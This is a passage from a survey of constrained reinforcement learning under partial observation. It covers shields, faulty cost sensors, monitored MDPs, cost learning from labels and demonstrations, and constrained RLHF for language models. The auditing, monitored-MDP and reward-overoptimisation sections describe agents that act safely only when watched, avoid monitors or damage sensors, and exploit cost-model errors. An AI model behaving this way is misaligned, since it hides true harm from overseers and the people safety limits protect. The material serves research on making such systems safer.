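They also conclude from a theorem that agents without privileged information underestimate risk, but this doesn't follow. The theorem compares the highest total an agent can reach when it sees the state to the highest it can reach when it has only its belief. When the total is a cost, this only means that an agent trying to maximize the cost could make it higher if it saw the state. For any given policy, the expected cost is the same whether or not the agent sees the state. Route A, for example, has a cost of 12 on crowded days and 0 on clear ones, and its average is 6 whether or not the robot can see the courtyard. The evidence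 for using privileged information therefore comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

### Blocking actions before the agent takes them

Safe SLAC and PIGDreamer learn from violations. A shield instead checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks any that could break a rule. The agent learns only from the remaining actions, so the rule holds from the first episode of training.

When the agent can't observe the state, the shield must track every state compatible with the observations so far. It blocks an action if the action could break the rule in any of those states. It must also check later steps, because a move that is harmless now, such as entering a one-way street, may leave the agent with no safe way out. This requires a model of which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities.

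Suppose the delivery robot must never make more than 4 close passes on one delivery. On Route A, it makes 12 on crowded days. With the 80% sensor, a "clear" reading doesn't rule out a crowd, so the shield blocks A every day and the robot scores 6 with B. With a perfect sensor, the shield allows A on clear days, so the robot scores $0.5 \times 8.2 + 0.5 \times 6 = 7.1$ and its average cost is 2. This kind of shield doesn't use probabilities, so even a 99.9% sensor wouldn't raise the robot's score.

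Hogewind and colleagues point out that shielding needs extensive prior knowledge, in the form of at least a partial model of the environment. They cite work by Carr, Jansen and colleagues on shields under partial observability, which Zaccaria and colleagues count among the successful applications in this field. A designer with a floor plan and a written rule may well be able to build a shield, but it is hard to see how one would get a reliable list of possible states from camera images of a busy street.

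### Rules about what happens when

Some rules depend on the order of events, such as "if you enter the workshop, visit the cleaning station before the kitchen". Temporal logic can express such rules precisely, and an automaton can track them. The planner by Kalagarla and colleagues needs a known model, so it doesn't solve the learning problem, but its tests show what an agent must do to follow such rules when it can't observe the state.

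In one test, the agent must reach a goal and avoid an object that is in one of two corners. From nearby, it can detect the object with probability 0.9 in one corner and 0.1 in the other. Under the resulting policy, the agent usually passes the corner with the 0.9 detection probability on its way to the goal. By the time it arrives, it has a good idea of where the object is and can collect its reward in the other corner.

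The policies satisfied the rule with at least the required probability in two of five test problems (0.70 and 0.72, both against a required 0.70). They fell short by up to 0.04 in the other three (0.79 against 0.80, 0.81 against 0.85, and 0.87 against 0.90). The theory allows such shortfalls, which shrink as the cap on the multipliers rises. In a test with a required probability of 0.90, raising the cap from 5 to 500 increased the achieved probability from 0.89 to 0.92.

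Because the planner returns a random mixture of policies, a few runs in the object test ignored the constraint and collected the most reward. The other runs kept the overall probability close to the requirement.

*Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic, 2021) applies the rule to the agent's belief instead. For the delivery robot, the rule could be "never enter the courtyard unless the probability of a crowd is below 0.25". After a "clear" reading, the robot believes the probability of a crowd is 0.2, so it may enter. The courtyard will still be crowded on one in five of those days, but the robot can check whether it is obeying the rule, which it couldn't do with a rule about the true state.

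Their method combines the belief with the automaton's state. For each combination, it learns the highest expected reward and the highest probability of satisfying the rule. It aims to learn these values from samples, without knowing the environment's probabilities. But the belief update uses those probabilities, so an agent that has to estimate them may break the rule even when its estimates indicate that it is complying. The paper's outline lists no section on experiments.

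### Adding more objectives

All of these methods maximise a single reward, although some allow several constraints. Like the planners for known models, they suit a user who states a preference in advance, but not one who wants to see the safe Pareto front before choosing or to improve the worst-performing objective.

The window model looks like the easiest starting point for a method that combines several objectives, explicit limits and partial observation. For any policy that uses the whole history, Zaccaria and colleagues construct a window policy with nearly the same reward and cost by matching how often the original policy takes each action in each window. The same construction should preserve any number of further objectives, each to within $\delta(l)$. Every point on the true safe front would then have a counterpart in the window model that is at most $\delta(l)$ worse on each objective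 and at most $\delta(l)$ over the limit.

In principle, CR-MOPO or constrained max-min learning could then run on windows as if they were states. The main obstacle is the number of states. A window of length 4 turns the gridworld's 49 cells into about 840,000 states. CR-MOPO's bound requires a number of rounds proportional to the number of states, so it would require about 17,000 times as many rounds as for an agent that sees its position.

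CSTRL would need a bigger change, because it guarantees that every policy it runs during training is safe. Its margins of error assume that each state has fixed probabilities for what comes next, but the probabilities after a window also depend on what came before it. More data wouldn't remove this error, so the algorithm would have to add $\delta(l)$ to its pessimistic cost estimates. The known safe policy's cost would also have to be further below the limit.

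With neural networks, CoMOGA could use a latent state in place of the true one. Safe SLAC trains its latent state to predict a single reward. A version for several objectives would have to predict each objective's reward separately, because the latent state might otherwise drop information that matters only under some preferences. For example, if a user cares only about saving energy, the robot always takes route C and needs no information about the courtyard. But the same network must retain that information for a user who cares about speed.

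A shield would be simpler to combine with several objectives, because its guarantee doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to maximise. It would keep blocking the same dangerous actions even if the user changed the preference halfway through a delivery, provided its model is right.

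## What happens when the cost signal is missing, sparse or wrong, or the constraint is unknown?

Safe SLAC, PIGDreamer and the window method of Zaccaria and colleagues can't observe the state, but they all receive the correct cost during training. Suppose instead that the delivery robot's proximity sensor misses half of all close passes. Routes A, B and C have true average costs of 6, 2 and 0, but the sensor records 3, 1 and 0. A robot that always takes A appears to meet its limit of 3 while making twice as many close passes as allowed.

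The Lagrangian method can't correct this. The measured cost of each delivery by A exactly equals the limit, so the multiplier starts at zero and stays there. An operator who sees a high score of 8.2 and a cost within the limit has no reason to look further.

More training makes the robot's cost estimate more precise but does not correct it. If the sensor misses each pass independently with probability 1/2, the measured average for A settles at 3 rather than 6, while its standard error falls from about 0.12 after 100 deliveries to 0.012 after 10,000. Safe exploration also fails, because the pessimistic cost estimates in S-OPS and CSTRL fall towards 3 as the data accumulate, and the coin toss then lets the robot take A almost every time.

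Errors that average out do less harm. If a sensor misses half the passes and counts the other half twice, its average count is correct, so the robot still learns the correct policy, but more slowly.

A sensor that fails only in some places can be worse than one that misses half of all close passes everywhere, because an agent that minimises measured cost tends to favour the places where the sensor fails. If the sensor works everywhere except in the courtyard, and all of A's close passes happen there, A has a measured cost of 0 and the robot will take it however strict the limit is.

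### Policies that need a running total

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that many agents with several objectives still need a reward signal after training. A fixed policy that depends only on the state doesn't need one, so a designer can train a robot using thermal cameras or motion-capture equipment to measure its rewards, then deploy it without that equipment.

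The exception is when the agent combines its objectives non-linearly within each episode. Constrained max-min learning maximises the lowest of the average returns, but an agent might instead maximise the average of each episode's lowest return. Its best action then depends on which objective is behind, so it needs to know the rewards accrued so far in the episode as well as the state.

In an example by Vamplew and Foale, the agent first chooses between two options. The steady option gives a total of 3 on each of two objectives. The risky option gives 4 on one objective, picked at random with equal probability, and then lets the agent add 4 to either objective. If the agent sees its rewards, it takes the risky option and adds 4 to the objective that got nothing, so its worst-objective score is always 4.

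Now suppose the designer removes the reward sensors after training and feeds the same policy predicted rewards. The risky option gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4), so a model trained on these rewards predicts the average, (2, 2). The policy never encountered that value in training, and no policy could tell from it which objective is behind. Half the time, the agent adds 4 to the wrong objective and ends with (8, 0) or (0, 8), so its average score falls to 2.

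If the agent trains on predicted rewards from the start, the risky option leads to predicted totals of (6, 2) or (2, 6), and the lower total is 2 in both cases. So the agent picks the steady option and scores 3. Vamplew and Foale recommend this approach when the designer knows in advance that rewards will be unavailable after deployment.

Their recommendation works in this example but not in general. Suppose the agent could also add 1.5 to both objectives after taking the risky option. The predicted totals would then be 3.5 each, better than the steady option's 3, but the true totals would be 5.5 and 1.5, so the agent would score only 1.5. A safer approach is to give the policy only predicted rewards as input but evaluate it on the true rewards during training. The agent would then learn that the steady option is best. This resembles PIGDreamer's use of privileged information, and Vamplew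 and Foale suggest that such methods may be worth adapting.

The argument should also apply to limits on the cost of each episode, but this is an inference, because their paper discusses only rewards. In the earlier example, the fast street adds 2 close passes and the slow street adds none. Suppose the limit is 3 on every delivery and the robot has already made either 0 or 2, with equal probability. A robot that counts its passes can take the fast street after 0 and the slow one after 2, so its total is always 2. A robot that relies on a cost model's average prediction uses an estimate of 1 in both cases. It always takes the fast street, because the predicted total is 3, and it makes 4 close passes on half of its deliveries. Without a counter, the robot can be sure of staying within the limit only if it assumes it has already made 2 and always takes the slow street.

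A limit on expected cost is less demanding. A robot that takes A on a quarter of its deliveries needs no sensor after training if conditions stay the same. But the state-augmented method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues needs one, because its multiplier still depends on measured costs. If the sensor fails and reports zeros, each delivery lowers the robot's multiplier by 0.12. The multiplier was never above 0.64 in the earlier training cycle, so it falls below 0.55 within one delivery, and from then on the robot always takes A.

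### Feedback that depends on a monitor

In some problems, the signal is missing only part of the time, and the agent can influence when it appears. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets feedback from its owner or from sensors in the home. If it spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, but the spill is just as undesirable.

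A monitored Markov decision process (monitored MDP) represents this with two linked processes. One is the ordinary environment, which produces a reward $r_t$ at every step. The other is the monitor, which has its own states and actions, such as a sensor that the agent can switch on. The monitor determines whether the agent sees $r_t$ or a symbol for "no reward observed", and it can charge for its use through a reward of its own, $r^m_t$. The agent maximises

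$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(r_t + r^m_t)\right],$$

which includes the rewards that it never sees.

An agent that treats missing rewards as zero can learn the wrong behavior. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10-by-10 grid. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. At any step it can request to see its reward, for a penalty of 0.2. An agent that counted missing rewards as zero learned to make the request at every step, because watering a plant seemed worthwhile only when the reward was visible. An agent that discarded the steps without a visible reward learned to make the request whenever it watered. A third agent, which trained a model to predict rewards from the steps where it had seen them, soon stopped making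 requests and earned the most.

If missing costs are filled in with zeros, a robot's unobserved close pass gets the lowest possible cost. This gives the robot a reason to avoid monitoring, and a penalty for monitoring gives it another. Parisi and colleagues warn that an agent shouldn't learn to escape negative feedback by avoiding monitoring or damaging sensors.

Ordinary exploration methods may also fail to find the monitor. An optimistic agent normally tries actions whose rewards it doesn't know, but repeating an action never reveals its reward while the monitor is off. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent must push a button before it can see what two coins are worth. An optimistic agent values both coins equally and collects the nearer, smaller one, because pushing the button seems to waste time.

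Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, address this with two kinds of episode. In some, the agent looks for rewards it has never observed. In the others, it maximises its estimated return, assuming that any reward it still hasn't seen has the lowest possible value. They prove that after a finite number of steps, which grows in proportion to $1/\rho$, the agent is nearly always close to the best policy under this worst-case assumption. The parameter $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability with which the monitor reveals a reward. If the monitor reveals rewards 5% of the time, the bound is 20 times as large as if it always did.

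In one of their tests, the agent had to reach a treasure while avoiding states whose rewards it could never observe. Their algorithm learned to avoid those states even when the monitor revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time. An earlier algorithm kept visiting them because nothing corrected its random initial guess about their value. However, the hidden rewards were in fact the worst possible, so assuming the worst about them couldn't hurt performance in this test. The new algorithm did better on 43 of 48 further benchmarks and about equally well on the other five.

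None of these experiments has a cost limit, but an agent that has one can be pessimistic in the same way, by assuming the highest possible cost for anything it hasn't observed. Suppose the delivery robot can never measure A's cost but knows it is at most 12 close passes. It can then take A on one delivery in ten and B on the rest, since $0.1 \times 12 + 0.9 \times 2 = 3$. This policy is safe but scores 6.22, compared with 6.55 if the robot knew the true cost.

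Kazemipour and colleagues' truthfulness assumption is a more serious restriction. It requires the monitor to either reveal the true reward or hide it. A sensor that records 3 close passes instead of 6 violates this assumption, so their guarantee doesn't cover under-reporting.

A learned cost model lets the agent estimate costs in places without a monitor, but it can extrapolate wrongly. A robot that has measured its close passes only in the mornings might predict too few for the hour when schools close. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) call this overgeneralisation in the journal version of their paper, and propose training several reward models and optimising the policy for the worst few. To apply this to costs, suppose five models predict 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 close passes on A. Their average of 6 would allow A on 25% of deliveries, while the average of the worst two, 7.5, would allow it on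 only 18%. This protects the robot where the models' predictions differ. If all five learned from a sensor that misses half the passes, they would all predict about 3, and using the worst two would not correct the error.

### Signals that arrive at different rates

A sparse signal is always available to the agent but rarely informative. A robot that has a collision on one delivery in 1,000 has a 37% chance of having none in its first 1,000 deliveries. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 deliveries without a collision. Meanwhile, the robot learns about its speed on every delivery.

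Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, faced such a mismatch on a large video platform. Watch time comes with every video, but a user may watch dozens without sharing or commenting. The aim was to maximise watch time while keeping shares, downloads and comments above minimum levels. (A minimum on a reward is equivalent to a limit on a cost with the sign reversed.)

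Each signal has its own critic, so that watch time doesn't drown out the rarer responses and each signal can have its own discount factor. The live test used 0.95 for watch time and 0 for interactions, so the interaction critic estimated only the user's immediate response to a video. Separate critics predicted the two signals slightly better than a single critic for their sum, with correlations 0.191% and 0.143% higher.

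The policy learns in two stages. The platform first trains a policy $\pi_I$ for interactions alone, then a second policy that increases watch time while staying close to the first. With one auxiliary policy, the target for the second stage is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_I(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $A(s,a)$ is how much more watch time action $a$ brings than the policy's average. Suppose $\pi_I$ chooses between two videos with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the second has an advantage of 1 in watch time while the first has 0. With $\lambda = 10$ the probabilities barely move, to 0.78 and 0.22. With $\lambda = 1$ they become 0.60 and 0.40, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the policy almost always picks the second.

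In the live test, 80% of users kept the platform's default ranking model, and each of four alternatives was shown to 5% of users. The table gives the change relative to the default over one day.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Separate critics, weighted sum | +0.283% | −1.075% | −0.519% | −0.773% |
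| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.336% | +3.324% | +1.785% | −0.618% |

The two-stage method kept most of the gain in shares and downloads, while the two weighted sums did not. Its lead in watch time is too small to mean much without error bars, which Cai and colleagues don't report. The table also doesn't show that the method satisfies a constraint. Cai and colleagues found it hard to choose minimum levels for the interactions, so they fixed $\lambda$ by hand instead of adjusting it to meet a limit, and comments fell below the default. The method is therefore a way to balance frequent and rare signals, and someone who applied it to collisions would still have to check the collision rate.

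### Learning a cost from safe and unsafe labels

If nobody has written down a cost function, a person can watch whole trajectories and label each one safe or unsafe. The learner then looks for step-by-step costs that explain the labels. A simple model is

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \tau) = \sigma\left(b - \sum_t \hat c(s_t, a_t)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $\hat c$ is the learned cost and $b$ is a learned threshold. Training adjusts $\hat c$ and $b$ to make the observed labels as likely as possible. Any constrained algorithm can then use the learned cost. As the policy changes, it reaches situations that the labelled trajectories didn't cover, so the person has to label new trajectories. The cost models used with language models are also trained on human judgements.

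You can't tell from a label on a whole trajectory which step incurred the cost. Suppose every unsafe delivery went through both Mill Street and Dock Street, and every safe one avoided both. The labels would fit equally well if the cost lay on Mill Street, on Dock Street, or was split between them, so a new route that uses only Mill Street could be safe or unsafe. One labelled delivery along that route would be more useful than a thousand more examples that use both streets. So would marking the first unsafe step, as the expert does in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference*. If that mark fell on Dock Street, after the robot had left Mill Street, it would mean that Mill Street alone hadn't made the delivery unsafe.

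The labels also don't record how large a violation is. If "unsafe" means more than 3 close passes, a delivery with 4 gets the same label as one with 12. The robot's best safe mixture meets the limit on average, yet a person would label 25% of its deliveries unsafe. The designer therefore has to decide whether to use the labels to enforce a limit on the average number of close passes or on the share of unsafe deliveries.

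Labelling mistakes can cause the same problem as the faulty sensor. If a person overlooks half of all unsafe deliveries at random, a well-fitted model estimates that each unsafe delivery has only a 50% chance of being unsafe. Labelling more deliveries makes that estimate more precise but not more accurate.

### Several rules for one set of demonstrations

Another approach is to watch an expert who already obeys the rule. If the expert passes up a higher-scoring option, something presumably forbids it. Suppose an experienced operator always sends the robot down route B, which scores 6, although route A scores 8.2. Each rule in the table explains this choice. The last two columns show which route the operator would choose under each rule if one new route became available, either D (score 7, 4 close passes) or E (score 10, 7 close passes). Of all the routes, only A crosses the courtyard.

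| Possible rule | Choice with D available | Choice with E available |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3 close passes per delivery | B | B |
| At most 5 close passes per delivery | D | B |
| Never enter the courtyard | D | E |
| No limit, but each close pass loses 0.7 points | B | E |

Recording the operator choosing B more times wouldn't distinguish these rules, but recording one choice in each new situation would. Even then, limits of 2 and 3 would fit equally well. The last row has no constraint, only a penalty on close passes. Similarly, an operator who always picks C may have a limit of zero close passes, or may put less than 1/8 of the weight on speed.

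Random choices by the operator can reveal more. If the limit applies to the average cost, the best policy takes A on a quarter of deliveries. Seeing A on 25 of 100 deliveries then implies a limit of about 3, with a standard error of 0.17. This calculation assumes the operator acts optimally and the learner knows the scores and costs.

The agent can also copy the expert without inferring the constraint. Expected costs depend only on the occupancy measure, so an agent that visits each state and action as often as the expert has the same expected cost under every possible cost function, including the true one. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) build on this in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* with SCOPIL, an algorithm that maximises a known reward while keeping the agent's policy close to the expert's. A Lagrange multiplier sets how heavily departures are penalised.

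The SCOPIL experiments used a simulated marble maze in which the ball must reach a hole without crossing a line or a circle. The agent learned from 40 demonstrated games and never received a signal when the ball crossed either one. The baselines were inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), which learns a cost by training a classifier to distinguish the expert's trajectories from the agent's, and an ordinary algorithm that ignores constraints.

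| Method | Violations per game | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPIL | 0.087 | −13.46 |
| ICRL | 1.54 | −11.88 |
| No constraint | 1.99 | −11.31 |

SCOPIL had far fewer violations but earned somewhat less reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros think ICRL failed because there were two ways around the circle and its agent took a path between them, which led through the circle.

In a harder maze with seven circles and two lines, SCOPIL averaged 1.71 violations per game, more than ICRL had in the simple one. ICRL wasn't tested on the harder maze, so we can't tell which would have done better there. All the test games also started from positions in the demonstrations, so they provide little evidence about performance in new situations. Copying also gives the designer no explicit rule to inspect or apply to a new route.

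### One objective known only from demonstrations

Policy orchestration uses one policy for the main goal and another for a learned rule, and switches between them. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) tested it on the video game Pac-Man. The agent knew the game's score, but it had to infer from 100 demonstrations that it shouldn't eat ghosts, which normally earns points. The demonstrations came from a trained program that took a random action 3% of the time, to imitate human error.

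The method has three parts:

1. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy that maximises the game score. It averaged about 1,676 points.
2. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the demonstrations, and the agent learns a second policy from that reward. This policy averaged about 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game.
3. An orchestrator learns which policy should act at each step. It is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which of several options works best in each situation. Here the situation is the distance to the nearest ghost that Pac-Man can eat.

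A weight $\lambda$ sets how much the inferred reward counts relative to the game score. At moderate values of $\lambda$, the orchestrator used the score-maximising policy when no ghost was edible and the cautious policy when one was. An observer can see which policy is in control at any moment, which makes the agent's behaviour easier to understand.

But $\lambda$ is a fixed weight and has the same weakness as a fixed penalty. The agent ate many ghosts with $\lambda$ up to 0.215 and almost none with $\lambda$ above 0.22, so a user who would accept one ghost every other game couldn't count on finding a weight that produces that rate.

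The experiment also provides an example of ambiguous demonstrations. As a check, Noothigattu and colleagues inferred a reward from games in which the agent maximised its score. Eating a ghost is worth 40% as much as winning the game in the true reward, but about twice as much as winning in the inferred one. They report that the two rewards still lead to almost the same optimal policies. The policies might differ more in a maze where the agent had to choose between eating ghosts and winning.

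### Choosing a remedy

If a sensor is known to miss costs, the simplest remedy is to tighten the limit. A designer who believes that the robot's sensor records half of all close passes can set the measured limit to 1.5. The table shows what happens if that belief is right and if it is wrong.

| Share of passes recorded | Measured cost of A and B | Best policy under the measured limit of 1.5 | True cost | Score |
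|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5 and 0.5 | Always A | 6 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 3 and 1 | A on a quarter of deliveries, otherwise B | 3 | 6.55 |
| 75% | 4.5 and 1.5 | Always B | 2 | 6 |

To set a safe limit on recorded cost, the designer needs to know the minimum share of the true cost that the sensor will record on any route. If the sensor records none of the cost in the courtyard, no limit on recorded cost is tight enough to guarantee safety.

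A pessimistic cost estimate is useful when the agent hasn't yet measured a cost, or when its cost models give different predictions. It doesn't correct a consistent bias, because new data repeat the same error. The most cautious version, which assumes 12 close passes on A whatever the sensor records, keeps the robot safe but prevents it from ever benefiting from its measurements.

Giving up some reward to measure a cost is worthwhile when the measurement is accurate and the agent can reuse what it learns. Knowing A's true cost raises the robot's score from 6.22 to 6.55 per delivery. Over 1,000 deliveries, the robot would gain 330 points, so it could give up as many as that to learn the cost. Taking more readings from the same faulty sensor would not improve its score.

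Of these remedies, only an independent audit can reveal an unknown bias, because it compares the sensor with another measurement. Suppose a person watches ten deliveries by A and counts 60 close passes, while the sensor records 30. The estimated recording rate is 50%, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. A cautious designer might assume a rate two standard errors lower, about 37%, and set the measured limit to 1.11. If the same pattern held over 100 audited deliveries, the limit could rise to 1.38, and the robot's score would rise from about 6.12 to 6.42.

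An auditor who misses some close passes can still help estimate the total. Suppose the auditor notes 40 close passes and the sensor records 30, with 20 on both lists. The auditor caught 20 of the sensor's 30, or two thirds. If the two miss passes independently, the auditor's 40 are also about two thirds of the total, so the total is about 60. If they tend to miss the same passes, for example in fog, this estimate is too low.

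The audited deliveries also have to be typical. If the robot can see the auditor, and training penalises it for the passes the auditor counts, it may learn to take B when someone is watching and A otherwise. Reviewing hidden recordings of randomly chosen deliveries would avoid this problem.

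## How are objectives and constraints combined when training language models?

A chatbot's developer cannot count harmful responses the way the delivery robot's designer can count close passes and check the sensor against an observer. Deciding whether a response is harmful takes judgement, and people can judge only a small share of the responses a model produces. Training therefore relies on a cost model fitted to human labels.

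Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats a language model as a policy, with the prompt $x$ as the state and the response $y$ as the action. Developers first train the model on example answers, which gives a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. People then compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model $r$ to predict which one they prefer. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ is $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the previous section. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the predicted reward. Large changes are discouraged by a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

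With a single reward model, people must weigh help against harm in every comparison. The constrained version trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model $c$ for harm:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. For a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy is

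$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

provided the policy can represent any set of probabilities.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) introduced this combination of human feedback and a cost limit. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. Separating the questions also raised agreement among crowdworkers, to 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

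The cost model learns from both the rankings and the safety labels. Rankings alone determine only the differences between costs, since adding 5 to every cost would leave every comparison unchanged. The labels make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, because training pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

Dai and colleagues initially wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but they considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Unlike close passes, these costs can be negative, so a very safe response can offset a harmful one.

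During training, a moving average of predicted costs determines whether the multiplier rises or falls. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, gives the update as

$$\ln \lambda \leftarrow \ln \lambda + \alpha \lambda\,(J_C - d),$$

where $J_C$ is the average predicted cost and $\alpha$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a cost 2 above the limit, a multiplier of 1 rises to 1.22 in one update. A multiplier of 0.01 rises by only 0.2%, so after a long safe period the penalty may respond slowly to new violations. As in the robot-control work of Bohez and colleagues, the policy update is divided by $1 + \lambda$ to keep its size stable.

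Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. In each round they collected new responses and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then updated the policy. From the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that provoked harmful responses, a practice called red-teaming.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means people would prefer it to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. The results are strong because they rest on human judgements rather than on the cost model used in training, but they cover only single-turn conversations, and some test prompts came from the same red-teaming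 as the training prompts.

### Stopping before the score misleads

Constraints can also keep training from over-optimizing a reward model. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to predict the next line of a conversation. They used two rewards: METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches a human reply, and a second reward that measures whether the reply has the same intent, such as asking a question.

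In one study of training with two rewards, researchers averaged several other automatic measures of wording and diversity as a stand-in for true quality. When they trained on either reward alone without a KL penalty, measured quality first rose and then fell as the reward kept rising. They call the reward value at which quality peaked the proxy point. If the rewards are correlated, the best pair of values can differ from the two separate proxy points, so they fitted a surface to measured quality as a function of both rewards and looked for its peak.

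One version of the method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each reward to reach its proxy point. If the proxy point is only a minimum, a reward's multiplier can fall to zero once the policy reaches that point, and the reward may drift higher as the other reward improves. If the reward must equal the proxy point, its multiplier can become negative and push the reward back down. Another version maximises a weighted sum of the rewards with a cap on each.

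Moskovitz and colleagues report that constrained training improved quality, but finding the proxy points requires measuring the quality that the reward models are supposed to predict. Their first approach needs several full training runs. Their second measures quality periodically and adjusts the proxy points during a single run. If human ratings replaced the automatic measures, either approach would need more labels during training.

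*L3Ms* (2024) handles constraints on rewards with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the policy approaches a limit. It tested more preferences than Moskovitz and colleagues did and used models 4.5 times as large.

### How training exploits errors in the cost model

Researchers call this rise and fall reward overoptimisation. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Gao and colleagues studied it with a large "gold" reward model that replaced human judges and labelled the data for smaller reward models. Training on a smaller model's reward improved the gold model's score at first but often reduced it later. Larger reward models and more data helped. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes the problem to uncertainty in the reward model and to training that moves the policy towards responses unlike those in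 the labelled data.

A cost model can fail in the same way. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses to some risky prompts are harmful, and the cost model detects 95% of those but gives the rest the same cost as harmless responses. A high multiplier eliminates the detected ones. If training treated all the remaining responses equally, 4.8% of them would be harmful. But a harmful response that fully answers the question may earn a higher helpfulness reward. If its reward is 2 points higher and $\beta = 1$, the formula above multiplies its odds by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and the harmful share becomes 27%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the share becomes 73%, although the predicted cost is the same in all three cases.

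A stronger KL penalty would slow this exploitation, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) notes that the penalty alone hasn't been enough to prevent it.

The constraint is therefore only partly observed. The language model has the whole prompt, but the true cost of its response has to be estimated by a cost model. Training also changes the responses that the cost model has to score. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or unsafe. In the next two rounds, newly trained cost models got 84.5% and 85.9% right. The drop probably reflects harder prompts from red-teaming as well as changes in the policy, so we can't tell how much is due to optimisation.

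Collecting new labels in every round, as Dai and colleagues did, helps, but someone still has to check the final policy independently. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset for this kind of training, shows that predicted costs fell after Safe RLHF, but those predictions come from a fixed cost model, and a policy that had learned to exploit the model could produce the same result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts rather than relying on predicted reward alone.

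### Several constraints at once

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for training language models. It generates a group of responses to the same prompt and standardises each response's reward by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. This avoids training a critic to estimate long-run value, but the standardisation can distort the weights on constraints.

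Suppose the standard deviation within a group is 4 for the reward and 0.5 for a cost. The multiplier gives the cost a weight of 0.8 and leaves 0.2 for the reward. If the algorithm combines them before standardising, their influence is proportional to $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$ for the reward and $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ for the cost. The reward has twice the influence of the cost, although its weight is a quarter as large.

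*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) standardises the reward and each cost separately before weighting them. Each cost is 1 if the response breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so its limit is the highest acceptable rate of violations. The reward's weight and the costs' multipliers always sum to 1.

The method was tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The objective was to give short responses, with constraints on correctness, format and whether the answer was a valid integer. The table shows the share of correct answers for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model.

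| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine, then standardise | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Standardise, then combine | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |

PPO-Lagrangian, the standard Lagrangian method with a critic, did slightly better on the largest model but much worse on the smaller two. On the largest model, the average response fell from 257 tokens to 120 when the signals were combined first, but fewer answers were correct. The order of two simple calculations can therefore greatly affect whether training satisfies a constraint.

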